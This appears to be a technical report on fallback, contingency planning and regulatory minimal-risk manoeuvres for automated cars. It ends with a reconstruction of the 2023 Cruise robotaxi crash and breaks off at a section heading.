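The monitor scores how unusual the current images are and triggers the fallback above a threshold. Sinha and colleagues set this threshold by a form of conformal calibration that covers a whole journey, since errors at successive moments are not independent. This took far fewer examples of bad conditions than retraining the network would have. A poor scoring method triggers the fallback more often than necessary but does not invalidate the guarantee. Engineers also have to decide how large an error counts as ordinary. Raising this bound makes the machine trigger the fallback less readily but operate more cautiously all the time.

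The guarantee is probabilistic, covers a limited time, and assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate. A recovery region is harder to find for a car than for a drone, because a traffic lane usually does not serve as one, though a hard shoulder may.

### Paired software in production cars

The chip maker NVIDIA sells DRIVE AV, a driving system that pairs a neural network with conventional software. The network turns sensor data directly into a path for most of the driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA announced that the system would reach American roads in the Mercedes-Benz CLA by the end of 2026. In that car, it is a Level 2 system, meaning that a human driver must supervise it.

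NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the pairing in an interview reproduced in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* (2026). He said of Alpamayo, the company's learned driving model, that "we don't know what it can't do". According to the NVIDIA product page, the classical side has its own safety-certified software for perception and planning. This partly answers Jackson and colleagues' objection to fallbacks that share the nominal controller's perception.

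Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, told Turing Post that the company calls this safety software Halos. In its safety report, NVIDIA also uses the name for a much wider programme of chips, tools and inspections. In the car, Halos includes rule-based functions that NVIDIA says it designed to behave within defined bounds.

How the car chooses between the AI's path and the classical side's is less clear. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports, citing NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq, that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. A filter, by contrast, would reject even the more comfortable path if it left no fallback. NVIDIA does say that Halos keeps the car within defined safety limits, which sounds more like a filter, but its launch announcement and product page don't specify those limits or how often the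 classical side overrides the AI.

RoboHorizon also reports that everything runs on a single chip, so one hardware fault might stop both sides. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system may return control to the driver after a failure, but a Level 3 or 4 car must keep operating until it reaches a minimal risk condition. The report says the company is still exploring software that decides which perception failures call for fail-safe behaviour.

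### ARIA's "gatekeeper"

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also uses the word "gatekeeper", but for something much broader than the Michigan algorithm. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a process in which advanced AI systems help to build a mathematical model of the world, prove limits on the probability that another AI system will cause harm in it, and train that system to be easier to verify. The programme adopted the pattern of a nominal controller and a fallback. Its planned "backup" policy would take control when verification of the high-performance policy failed, and would offer stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations but lower performance. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since abandoned its original plan for the machine-learning part, cancelled a second funding call for applications in physical systems, and in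 May 2026 refocused the £59 million programme on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity.

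## Contingency planning: preparing for several named events

The fallbacks described so far have to work whatever happens within stated bounds. In *contingency planning*, engineers instead pick out the few events that matter most at a given moment, such as ice on the next bend, and have the car keep a specific plan ready for each. Somebody has to name the events in advance, but the car can then drive more freely the rest of the time.

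### Two plans with the same first action

Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, describe a controller that prepares for one event. This form of model predictive control (MPC) computes two plans together, a nominal plan for the expected road and a contingency plan for the feared event:

$$\min \sum_{k=0}^{N} \left[(1-P)\, j(x_k^n, u_k^n) + P\, j(x_k^c, u_k^c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_0^n = u_0^c.$$

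$n$ and $c$ mark the nominal and contingency plans, $j$ is the cost of a state and command, and $P$ is the weight the engineers give to the event. Each plan has its own constraints and its own model of the car. If there may be ice ahead, the contingency plan uses a model with less grip. If a parked car's door may open, the contingency plan must steer around the space the door could fill, while the nominal plan has no such constraint.

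As in Fallback-Safe MPC, both plans must begin with the same command, so the car can still avoid the danger if the event happens.

A small example from the same paper shows what $P$ does. A point moves forward one unit per step towards a hurdle ten steps away, which may spring up to a height of 1. The point can move up by any amount $u$ at each step, at a cost of $u^2$. The nominal plan ignores the hurdle, so it makes no move after the shared first one. The contingency plan spreads the remaining height over nine steps. The expected cost is

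$$u_0^2 + P\,\frac{(1-u_0)^2}{9}, \quad \text{which is lowest at} \quad u_0 = \frac{P}{9+P}.$$

With $P = 0.25$, the first move is 0.027. A controller that always plans for the worst case would move 0.1. With $P = 0$, the point would stay on its line until the hurdle moved. The contingency plan must clear the hurdle in every case, so $P$ affects how abrupt the avoidance would be, but not whether it is possible.

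$P$ need not equal the true probability of the event. When Alsterda and Gerdes gave the hurdle a 10% chance of springing up at each step, it rose at some point in about 65% of runs, yet a $P$ of about 0.25 gave the lowest average cost. The hurdle starts well below the point's path, so if it rises late, the point has to do little or nothing to avoid it.

### Tests with ice and a car door

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes a test in which an automated Volkswagen GTI took a left-hand bend at 5 m/s, first on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25 and then on polished ice with a coefficient of 0.10. At that speed, the tightest bend the tyres can hold has a radius of about 10 metres on the snow and about 25 metres on the ice.

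An ordinary MPC controller, which assumed snow throughout, followed the middle of the lane onto the ice. The car lost grip, slid across the edge of the road and recovered only when it reached snow again. Once it was on the ice, no steering could have kept it on the road. The contingency controller moved the car to the outside of the lane before the bend and turned in early, which made the curve gentler. The car still drifted 20 centimetres over the edge when there was ice. It took the same cautious line when there was only snow, but lost little by doing so.

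The 20 centimetres show that the guarantee was not strict. The controller heavily penalised crossing the edge of the road but did not rule it out, and its simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice offered. The controller also adjusted only the steering, and Alsterda and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

In the 2021 test, a two-tonne research car called X1 drove at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door could open 1 metre into the lane at 2 m/s. With $P$ set to 25%, X1 had already shifted about 11 centimetres away from the parked car when the door began to open, and it then steered around the door. With $P = 0$, it stayed in the middle of the lane until the door moved, then swerved, steering at the fastest rate the controller allowed.

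The door's limited speed makes this possible. If X1 is 3 metres away, it will reach the door in a quarter of a second, and the door can open only half a metre in that time. If the door could open instantly, the car would always have to leave the full metre free. The controller received the door's position and speed in advance, so the test shows that the car can prepare for a hazard but not that it can recognise one. Alsterda and Gerdes leave recognition to other software.

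### Why a possible cut-in is difficult

Other drivers, unlike bends and doors, respond to the car. Zheng and colleagues distinguish *reactive* methods, which act once the car has detected or reliably inferred an event, such as a van cutting in, from *proactive* ones, which prepare while the outcome is still uncertain.

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s and catching up with a van doing 20 m/s in the next lane. The van's driver might pull into the car's lane at any time until the gap has shrunk to 10 metres. The car takes 0.5 seconds to detect this and apply the brakes, and then slows by 6 m/s every second, so it needs a gap of at least 13.3 metres to slow to the van's speed without hitting it. If the van pulls out when the gap is 10 metres and the car has not already started slowing down, the car will hit it while going 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) faster than the van.

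A planner that prepares only for the worst case avoids the crash by treating the lane ahead as occupied. It slows the car to 20 m/s and keeps it behind the van for as long as the van might pull out, which could be the rest of the journey.

A proactive planner can slow the car to 28.3 m/s before it gets within 13.3 metres of the van. At that speed, 10 metres is just enough room to brake. If the van stays in its lane, the car speeds up again and passes, having driven 1.7 m/s slower for a few seconds. This plan works only if the van's driver doesn't pull out when the gap is less than 10 metres, and a driver who fails to check the mirror might.

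Trautman (2013) studied the extreme case of overcaution, the *freezing robot problem*, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. In a dense crowd, a robot's planner may classify every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a path exists. More accurate predictions of each person's movements don't solve this. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, a planner that has their exact paths will still detect no gap, although they would have made room for the robot.

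Trautman tested several planners in 488 robot runs through crowds in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that made the more cautious assumption, that people would not step aside for the robot, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled this cooperation. But relying on people to step aside is riskier for a car at 30 m/s than for a slow robot.

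### Scenario trees

To prepare for several events, or for one event after another, a planner can use a *scenario tree*. The tree branches wherever another driver might do different things, and the planner works out what the car should do on each branch. Zheng and colleagues set two conditions for every pair of branches $b$ and $b'$:

$$u_k^b = u_k^{b'} \ \text{ for all } k < \tau(b,b'), \qquad x_N^b \in C_b.$$

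Here $\tau(b,b')$ is the first step at which the car can tell the two branches apart from its observations. Until then, both branches must use the same commands. Without this rule, the planner could have the car brake a second before the van moves, but only in the futures in which the van pulls out. The shared first action of Alsterda and Gerdes is the simplest case of the rule.

The other condition is that each branch $b$ must end in $C_b$, a control-invariant set for the situation on that branch. From any state in this set, a fallback can keep the car safe, for example at a standstill or at a safe distance behind another vehicle.

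Designers also have to decide when the branches may separate. If they separate too early, the car may not yet be able to determine which branch applies, while never separating them leaves a single plan for the worst case. Some planners use reachable sets to find the last moment at which every branch still has a safe continuation. Others wait until the predicted futures differ by more than a set threshold, which is quicker to compute but depends on choosing the threshold well.

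### Overtaking with a branching plan

Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car that had to overtake another vehicle and move in front of it. The other driver could hold their speed, slow down or change lanes towards the car. The car stayed behind when it used a worst-case planner, but edged forward when it used the branching planner. After 2.5 seconds, the predicted chance of a lane change had fallen far enough that the car overtook.

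The car edged forward because, in the planner's model, the other driver was less likely to change lanes when the space was occupied. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes such models from simpler ones, in which the other driver behaves much the same whatever the car does. A planner using a simpler model would have no reason to edge forward. The simulated driver, however, chose each manoeuvre using the same model as the planner. Real drivers may respond differently or not notice the car at all.

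To allow for errors in the model, Chen and colleagues let the planner overestimate the probability of bad outcomes. The planner can raise a branch's probability from $p$ to at most $p/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a caution parameter between 0 and 1. A lane change with a probability of 5% can count as up to 5.6% when $\alpha = 0.9$ and up to 50% when $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.1, the simulated car stayed behind the other vehicle, much as it had with the worst-case planner.

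Chen and colleagues' planner multiplies the penalty for a collision by the probability of the branch it occurs on, so a crash on an unlikely branch adds little to the total the planner minimises. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) warns that inaccurate probabilities can lead to unsafe plans. With hard safety constraints on every branch, safety would no longer depend on the probabilities, but only for the behaviours included in the tree.

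The tree also grows very quickly as other vehicles are added. With three possible manoeuvres and two branching points, one other vehicle produces 9 possible futures, which Chen and colleagues' software could handle in under 100 milliseconds. Three vehicles that act independently produce 729, and five produce 59,049. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits this growth by splitting branches only during the first few steps and then extending each one. Planners can also leave out unlikely combinations, but one of those may cause a crash.

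### An optimistic plan with a fail-safe backup

A planner can use probabilities without relying on them for safety if it also checks a fallback. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, combined an optimistic planner with fail-safe trajectories like those tested on the BMW in Munich. The optimistic planner has to meet each safety constraint only with a set probability:

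$$\Pr(x_k \text{ is safe}) \ge \beta.$$

In the main simulations $\beta$ was 0.8, which would be far too low for a planner working alone. But the car executes the first command of the optimistic plan only if a fail-safe trajectory exists from the state that follows. If the optimistic planner finds no plan, the car takes the first step of a new fail-safe trajectory, or continues with the stored one if the software finds no new one. The proof is the usual induction, and it assumes that other drivers follow the modelled traffic rules and that no vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car.

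The researchers simulated a three-lane motorway with five other vehicles. In ordinary traffic, the combined planner overtook two slower vehicles and stayed close to its target speed of 27 m/s. The fail-safe planner alone never overtook. Its total penalty, which mostly measures lost speed, was about 40,300, compared with 11.3 for the combined planner.

In an emergency scenario, a vehicle in the left lane braked to a halt, the one behind it swerved into the middle lane, and a vehicle ahead of the self-driving car slowed. Using only the optimistic planner, the self-driving car moved into the middle lane and collided with the swerving vehicle. With the combined planner, it began the same lane change, then returned to the right lane under fail-safe control and overtook later.

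Brüdigam and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with random starting positions, and none ended in a collision. The other vehicles kept to their lanes and speeds throughout, which weakens this evidence. The researchers designed the single emergency scenario to make the optimistic planner fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

The software was also too slow for a car. Computing the two plans took an average of 0.26 seconds in ordinary traffic and 0.37 seconds in the emergency, but the car needed a new command every 0.2 seconds. The car can follow its stored trajectory when a new plan is late, but if most plans were late, it would spend much of its time braking. The researchers used general-purpose software on a desktop computer, so a faster version seems feasible.

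### Which events suit which method

In their review, Zheng and colleagues find that researchers mostly handle faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor or actuator, by switching to a fallback. A component often fails abruptly, and the car must then quickly stabilise itself or come to a safe stop. For uncertain interactions with other road users, researchers increasingly use branching plans, because the car can gain information by waiting and may influence what others do.

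This is what researchers do, but it is not always what works best. In the ice test, the car had already lost the grip any fallback would need by the time it could detect the ice. A reactive fallback was therefore a poor fit, even though it might seem suited to a change in how the car itself responds. Preparing in advance makes sense when the event would also weaken the fallback.

Zheng and colleagues expect future cars to combine the two approaches. A branching planner would choose the manoeuvre a few times a second, and a faster safety filter would check each command. The planner would keep the car out of states where the filter has to brake hard, and the filter would catch the planner's mistakes.

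Neither approach offers a general formal guarantee against kinds of events that nobody foresaw, such as a scene that the perception software misinterprets because it resembles nothing in the training data. A branching planner has no branch for such an event. A fallback may still work, but proving that it will requires a limit on the perception error, and engineers can't set a reliable limit for scenes they haven't imagined.

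Researchers are therefore testing AI models with broad general knowledge for this task. In a system that Zheng and colleagues describe, a fast test flags unusual scenes and a slower language model selects a response. A branching planner keeps several fallback manoeuvres available until the language model finishes. The developers tested the system in a driving simulator and on quadrotor landings. It can help only if the fast test flags the scene and one of the available manoeuvres is safe there.

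## What regulations require a car to do when it cannot continue

Regulators want a self-driving car to have a fallback because there may be nobody in the car who can take over when the software fails or the weather becomes too bad for it. Most of their rules take their terms from a document that isn't law.

### Who has to perform the fallback

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. It uses *fallback* for what happens when the automated system can't continue, either because something has broken or the car is leaving its *operational design domain*, the conditions its designers intended it for. Somebody must then drive on manually or bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) quotes the current definition, from 2021,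 as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that gets the car there is called the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, although J3016 doesn't use that term.

| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
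| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

A Level 3 car may stop itself if the driver doesn't respond. J3016 does not require this, but Japan does. Karakaya explains that Level 4 differs mainly in reliability. A Level 3 car might pull onto the shoulder if it is free, whereas a Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition anywhere in its operational design domain. The Level 4 car's designers may prevent a passenger from taking over if that lowers the risk of a crash.

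The definition leaves open where the car should stop. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that this makes Level 4 a tautology. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach in the circumstances, any system that reliably stops reaches one. A car that can only stop in its own lane would count as Level 4, yet such a car has long been the standard example of Level 3.

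The essay proposes two terms instead of one. The *attainable* condition is the best state the automated system can reach as it is. The *expected* condition is the state a working system would reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the attainable condition, but the wheels and brakes still work, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder and the system has failed.

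Under this proposal, a developer can't lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply. The essay concedes that it is hard to draw a line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

### Three ways to stop

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard ISO 23793-1, classifies the manoeuvres themselves. A study from Keio University in Japan, *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), lists its three types:

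- In a *straight stop*, the car brakes without steering.
- In an *in-lane stop*, it brakes and steers to stay in its lane.
- In a *road-shoulder stop*, it changes lanes to get out of the traffic.

A car that can't detect the lane markings can only stop in a straight line, which can take it out of its lane on a bend. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s (90 km/h), it travels 78 metres before it stops. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 6 metres to the side of where it should be, which is more than the width of a lane.

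The standard sets requirements and test procedures only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, not for the manoeuvre that gets a car out of traffic. It also does not specify how a car should detect a failure and decide to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore meet the standard's braking requirements but start braking too late.

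### UN Regulation 157: from warning to standstill

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the first binding international rules for automated driving. It covers lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver does something else. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. An amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

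If the driver doesn't respond, the sequence is as follows:

1. The system issues a *transition demand*, a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It keeps driving and may slow down, but normally doesn't stop yet.
2. After 4 seconds at most, the warning becomes more insistent and must include a vibration.
3. The minimal risk manoeuvre starts 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest. After a severe failure it may start immediately.
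4. The hazard lights come on and the car slows down, aiming for no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or if there is a severe failure.
5. The car stops wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. That can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane.
6. The system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again until a person drives it.

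If a handover to the driver is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must request it early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the exit. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². So unless the car slows down earlier, the system must warn the driver at least 524 metres before the exit.

Drivers often intervene before the sequence finishes. Across four studies, Karakaya found that drivers tended to prefer a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and that this was the main reason they intervened.

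Reaching the shoulder can mean crossing a lane of faster traffic. If the sensors detect nobody approaching in that lane, the software must assume that a car is at the edge of their rear range, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Koschi's phantom vehicles in hidden areas follow the same idea. The lane change must not force the imaginary car to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². With a limit of 130 km/h and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a car doing 80 km/h needs a clear view of about 87 metres behind it to move into a slower lane, and a car doing 40 km/h needs about 169 metres. Braking first therefore makes it harder to leave the lane, and a car with short-range rear sensors may get stuck in it.

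### The cut-in criterion

Regulation 157 treats an imminent collision separately. In an *emergency manoeuvre*, the car may brake as hard as it can or swerve. The system continues driving once the danger has passed, whereas a minimal risk manoeuvre ends the automated trip. The fail-safe trajectories tested in Munich are emergency manoeuvres.

No car can avoid every collision, so the regulation sets a limit for vehicles that cut in. The system must avoid the collision if

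$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \cdot 6} + 0.35.$$

$v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, and $TTC$ is the time to collision in seconds, the gap divided by that difference. $TTC$ is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, and the vehicle must keep a constant speed.

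Multiplying both sides by $v_{rel}$ shows that the gap must exceed $0.35\,v_{rel} + v_{rel}^2/12$. This is the distance the car gains on the other vehicle during a 0.35-second delay and then while braking at 6 m/s².

In the earlier example, a van pulls out at 20 m/s in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The system has to avoid a crash if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. At 10 metres, a car that reacts and brakes exactly as the formula assumes hits the van at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h), and the crash is classed as unavoidable. The car could have avoided it by easing off a few seconds earlier, as a proactive planner would. The regulation also requires the system to anticipate vehicles that may cut in and, in cases outside the formula, to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. But it sets no numerical standard for anticipation, and manufacturers will find the formula much easier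 to test.

### Rules for cars without a driver

A driverless car can't issue a transition demand, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when they reach the edge of their operational design domain or a failure prevents them from driving. Deceleration is again limited to 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe, and the car must stop "in the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. An operator may also ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h.

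After a crash, the car must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The clause does not require it to check first whether somebody is underneath. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves but does not change the general rules for the manoeuvre. Cars that park themselves must go straight to a minimal risk condition if they detect damage or misuse.

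The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a global technical regulation that other countries can write into their own law. The January draft already required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports.

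The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), which summarises the committee papers, reports that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of cars on the road.

The UN texts call the fallback a *mitigated risk condition*. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the global technical regulation set the deceleration at 4 m/s² in part of one annex. Under the guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether it stops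 in the lane, leaves the motorway or drives to the nearest parking space.

In April 2026, SAE pointed out that leaving the end state open affects what manufacturers must report, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, and the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stops just over the crest of a hill could therefore count as a success in the statistics.

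How far the rules apply depends on the country. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the global technical regulation but may decline to adopt the text if it explains why. In January 2026 its road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft, including on any conflicts with American standards and effects on innovation (*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, 2026). China's representative told the UN committee that month that the country was basing its national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In Britain, lane-keeping systems need approval under Regulation 157, and a separate list identifies the vehicles that count as self-driving, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

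### The risk of stopping

All these rules describe how a car should stop more fully than the danger of being stopped. Regulation 157 gives numbers for braking, warning time and the gap to an approaching car, but for the stopping place it requires only the lowest achievable risk. Some vagueness is justified, because a rule that every car must reach the shoulder would force a car with broken side sensors to change lanes blind. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, makes a similar point with two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward LiDAR might stop immediately.

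But if the right choice depends on the circumstances, somebody has to compare the options. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argued for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different kinds of degradation. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* goes further. It criticises current standards for not covering the variety of real situations, and proposes that a car choose a *minimal risk event*, which combines a manoeuvre with the condition it ends in. The car would pick the combination with the lowest overall risk, given what triggered the event.

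Some invented figures, in crashes per 100,000 stops, show why the combination matters.

| Option | Risk during the manoeuvre | Risk while standing there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Reach the shoulder, all sensors working | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reach the shoulder, side sensors broken | 100 | 5 | 105 |

Stopping in the lane is always the safer manoeuvre, but it always leaves the car in a more dangerous place than the shoulder. When both risks are added together, the shoulder is the safer choice until the side sensors break. The weakness of the proposal is that real figures for these risks would be hard to get, since they depend on the road, the traffic and how quickly help arrives. They would also have to include people who are not in the crash, such as those behind an ambulance that a stopped robotaxi is blocking.

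### Choosing a manoeuvre with broken sensors

The Keio researchers tried to make this choice in software for motorway driving. When LiDAR and radar fail on one side of the car, their program puts a virtual object in the blind area. If the blind area is ahead, the object is a stationary obstacle where the car last detected a vehicle, or 200 metres ahead if there was none. If it is behind, the object is a car approaching at the speed limit. The program then picks one of seven actions, from braking in a straight line to changing lanes, based on which sensors still work and how soon the car would reach the objects around it.

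In one simulation, a car with failed rear sensors was driving at 22 m/s. Another car was 50 metres behind it, approaching at 30 m/s, with a driver who took 2 seconds to react. When the first car simply braked at 4 m/s², the highest rate that Regulation 157 and the EU rules normally allow, the other car hit it after 2.75 seconds. (The stated speeds and gap suggest the collision would have come nearer 3.5 seconds.) The researchers' program instead held the car's speed for most of the first 5 seconds, braked briefly because a vehicle in front had slowed, and then stopped without a crash.

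So a car can obey the deceleration limit and still cause the collision it is meant to prevent. But the better result depends on an external display that announces the manoeuvre. The simulated driver behind responded to the display and began braking 2 seconds later, while the car ahead was still moving at nearly full speed. A real driver might not notice or understand the message.

In another simulation, the left-hand sensors had failed. The car slowed down, waited for a gap, moved into the right-hand lane after 7.5 seconds and began moving onto the shoulder after 12. Three simulated scenarios are a small test, and all three involved complete sensor failures. A sensor that gives wrong readings may be more dangerous than one that gives none.

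In the remaining scenario, which is the most awkward for any rule about stopping, the front sensors had failed, so the program assumed a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead. The working rear sensors detected a real car closing in from behind. The program prioritised the obstacle, because a driver who hits something in front is usually liable, and stopped 1.3 metres short of it. The researchers acknowledge that if the car behind had been closer or faster, braking for an object that might not exist could have caused a real crash.

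## The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over makes a car safer only if its software correctly detects what is around and underneath the car. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped beneath it.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope. He advises readers to assume the two reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

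### Second by second

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both accelerated across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman walked into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Time zero in the table is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | Event | Software's estimate or decision |
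|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 km/h | She steps into the crosswalk | She will be out of the lane before the car arrives, so keep accelerating |
| −4.7 | 24 km/h | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the planner doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | Neither she nor the Nissan will enter the robotaxi's path |
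| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Tracking of her has been intermittent for over a second |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | She is lying just ahead of the car | Something unidentified occupies the space ahead, so brake hard |
| 0 | 30 km/h | The front bumper hits her | Side impact |
| 0.23 | Falling | The left front wheel runs over her | Still a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops | This is not an acceptable place to stop |
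| 1.83 | Rising to 12 km/h | It sets off again, dragging her | Pull over in the outermost lane |
| 5.8 | 12 km/h or less | Her body resists the car's motion | The wheel speeds disagree, so stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops 6 metres further on, with a rear wheel on her legs | |

The woman spent 2.6 seconds crossing the robotaxi's lane, and the car more than doubled its speed in that time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

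Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching her if it had sent the brake command as she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the command about half a second later and slowed by less than 1 km/h before it hit her.

The robotaxi also had an earlier chance to stop. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car at that speed needs 10 metres to stop. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timeline.

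### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a fallback in four steps:

1. It detected the impact from several streams of sensor data.
2. It sorted the object into one of two classes, motor vehicles and vulnerable road users. Anything that it couldn't identify counted as a vulnerable road user.
3. It worked out whether the impact was at the front, rear or side, using the object's tracked position just before contact.
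4. It estimated the severity from this information and selected a manoeuvre. For a frontal impact with a pedestrian this would have been an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. For the supposed side impact it was a stop in the outermost lane.

The second step worked. The software no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian, but because of the cautious default, this did not change its response. The third step failed, and the software placed her beside the car. She was so low and close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this step could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

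The robotaxi would not have driven on without a second error. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the stopping place.

In control terms, the software chose its fallback from a single estimate of the state, $\hat{x}$. If $R$ is the recoverable set of the pull-over, meaning the states from which it is safe, the software in effect relied on

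$$\hat{x} \in R.$$

Its observations also fitted other states, in which the woman was in front of the car or under it. If $\hat{X}$ is the set of all states that fit the observations, the safe condition is

$$\hat{X} \subseteq R.$$

Pulling over fails this test because the pedestrian is under the car in some of those states, and moving would drag her. Staying still wouldn't drag her in any of them, although another vehicle might hit the stopped robotaxi.

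Cruise designed the pull-over to move the car out of active traffic, assuming this would reduce risk. That assumption can easily be wrong after a collision. In the invented figures used earlier to compare stopping places, reaching the shoulder with working sensors prevented 36 crashes per 100,000 stops. If dragging a trapped person is as bad as one of those crashes, the benefit disappears once the chance that someone is under the car exceeds about 1 in 2,800. The chance is surely much higher just after the car has hit a pedestrian. Even after a real side impact, a person could fall under the rear wheels, so the rule was doubtful even if the car identified the impact correctly.

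### Which checks would have caught it

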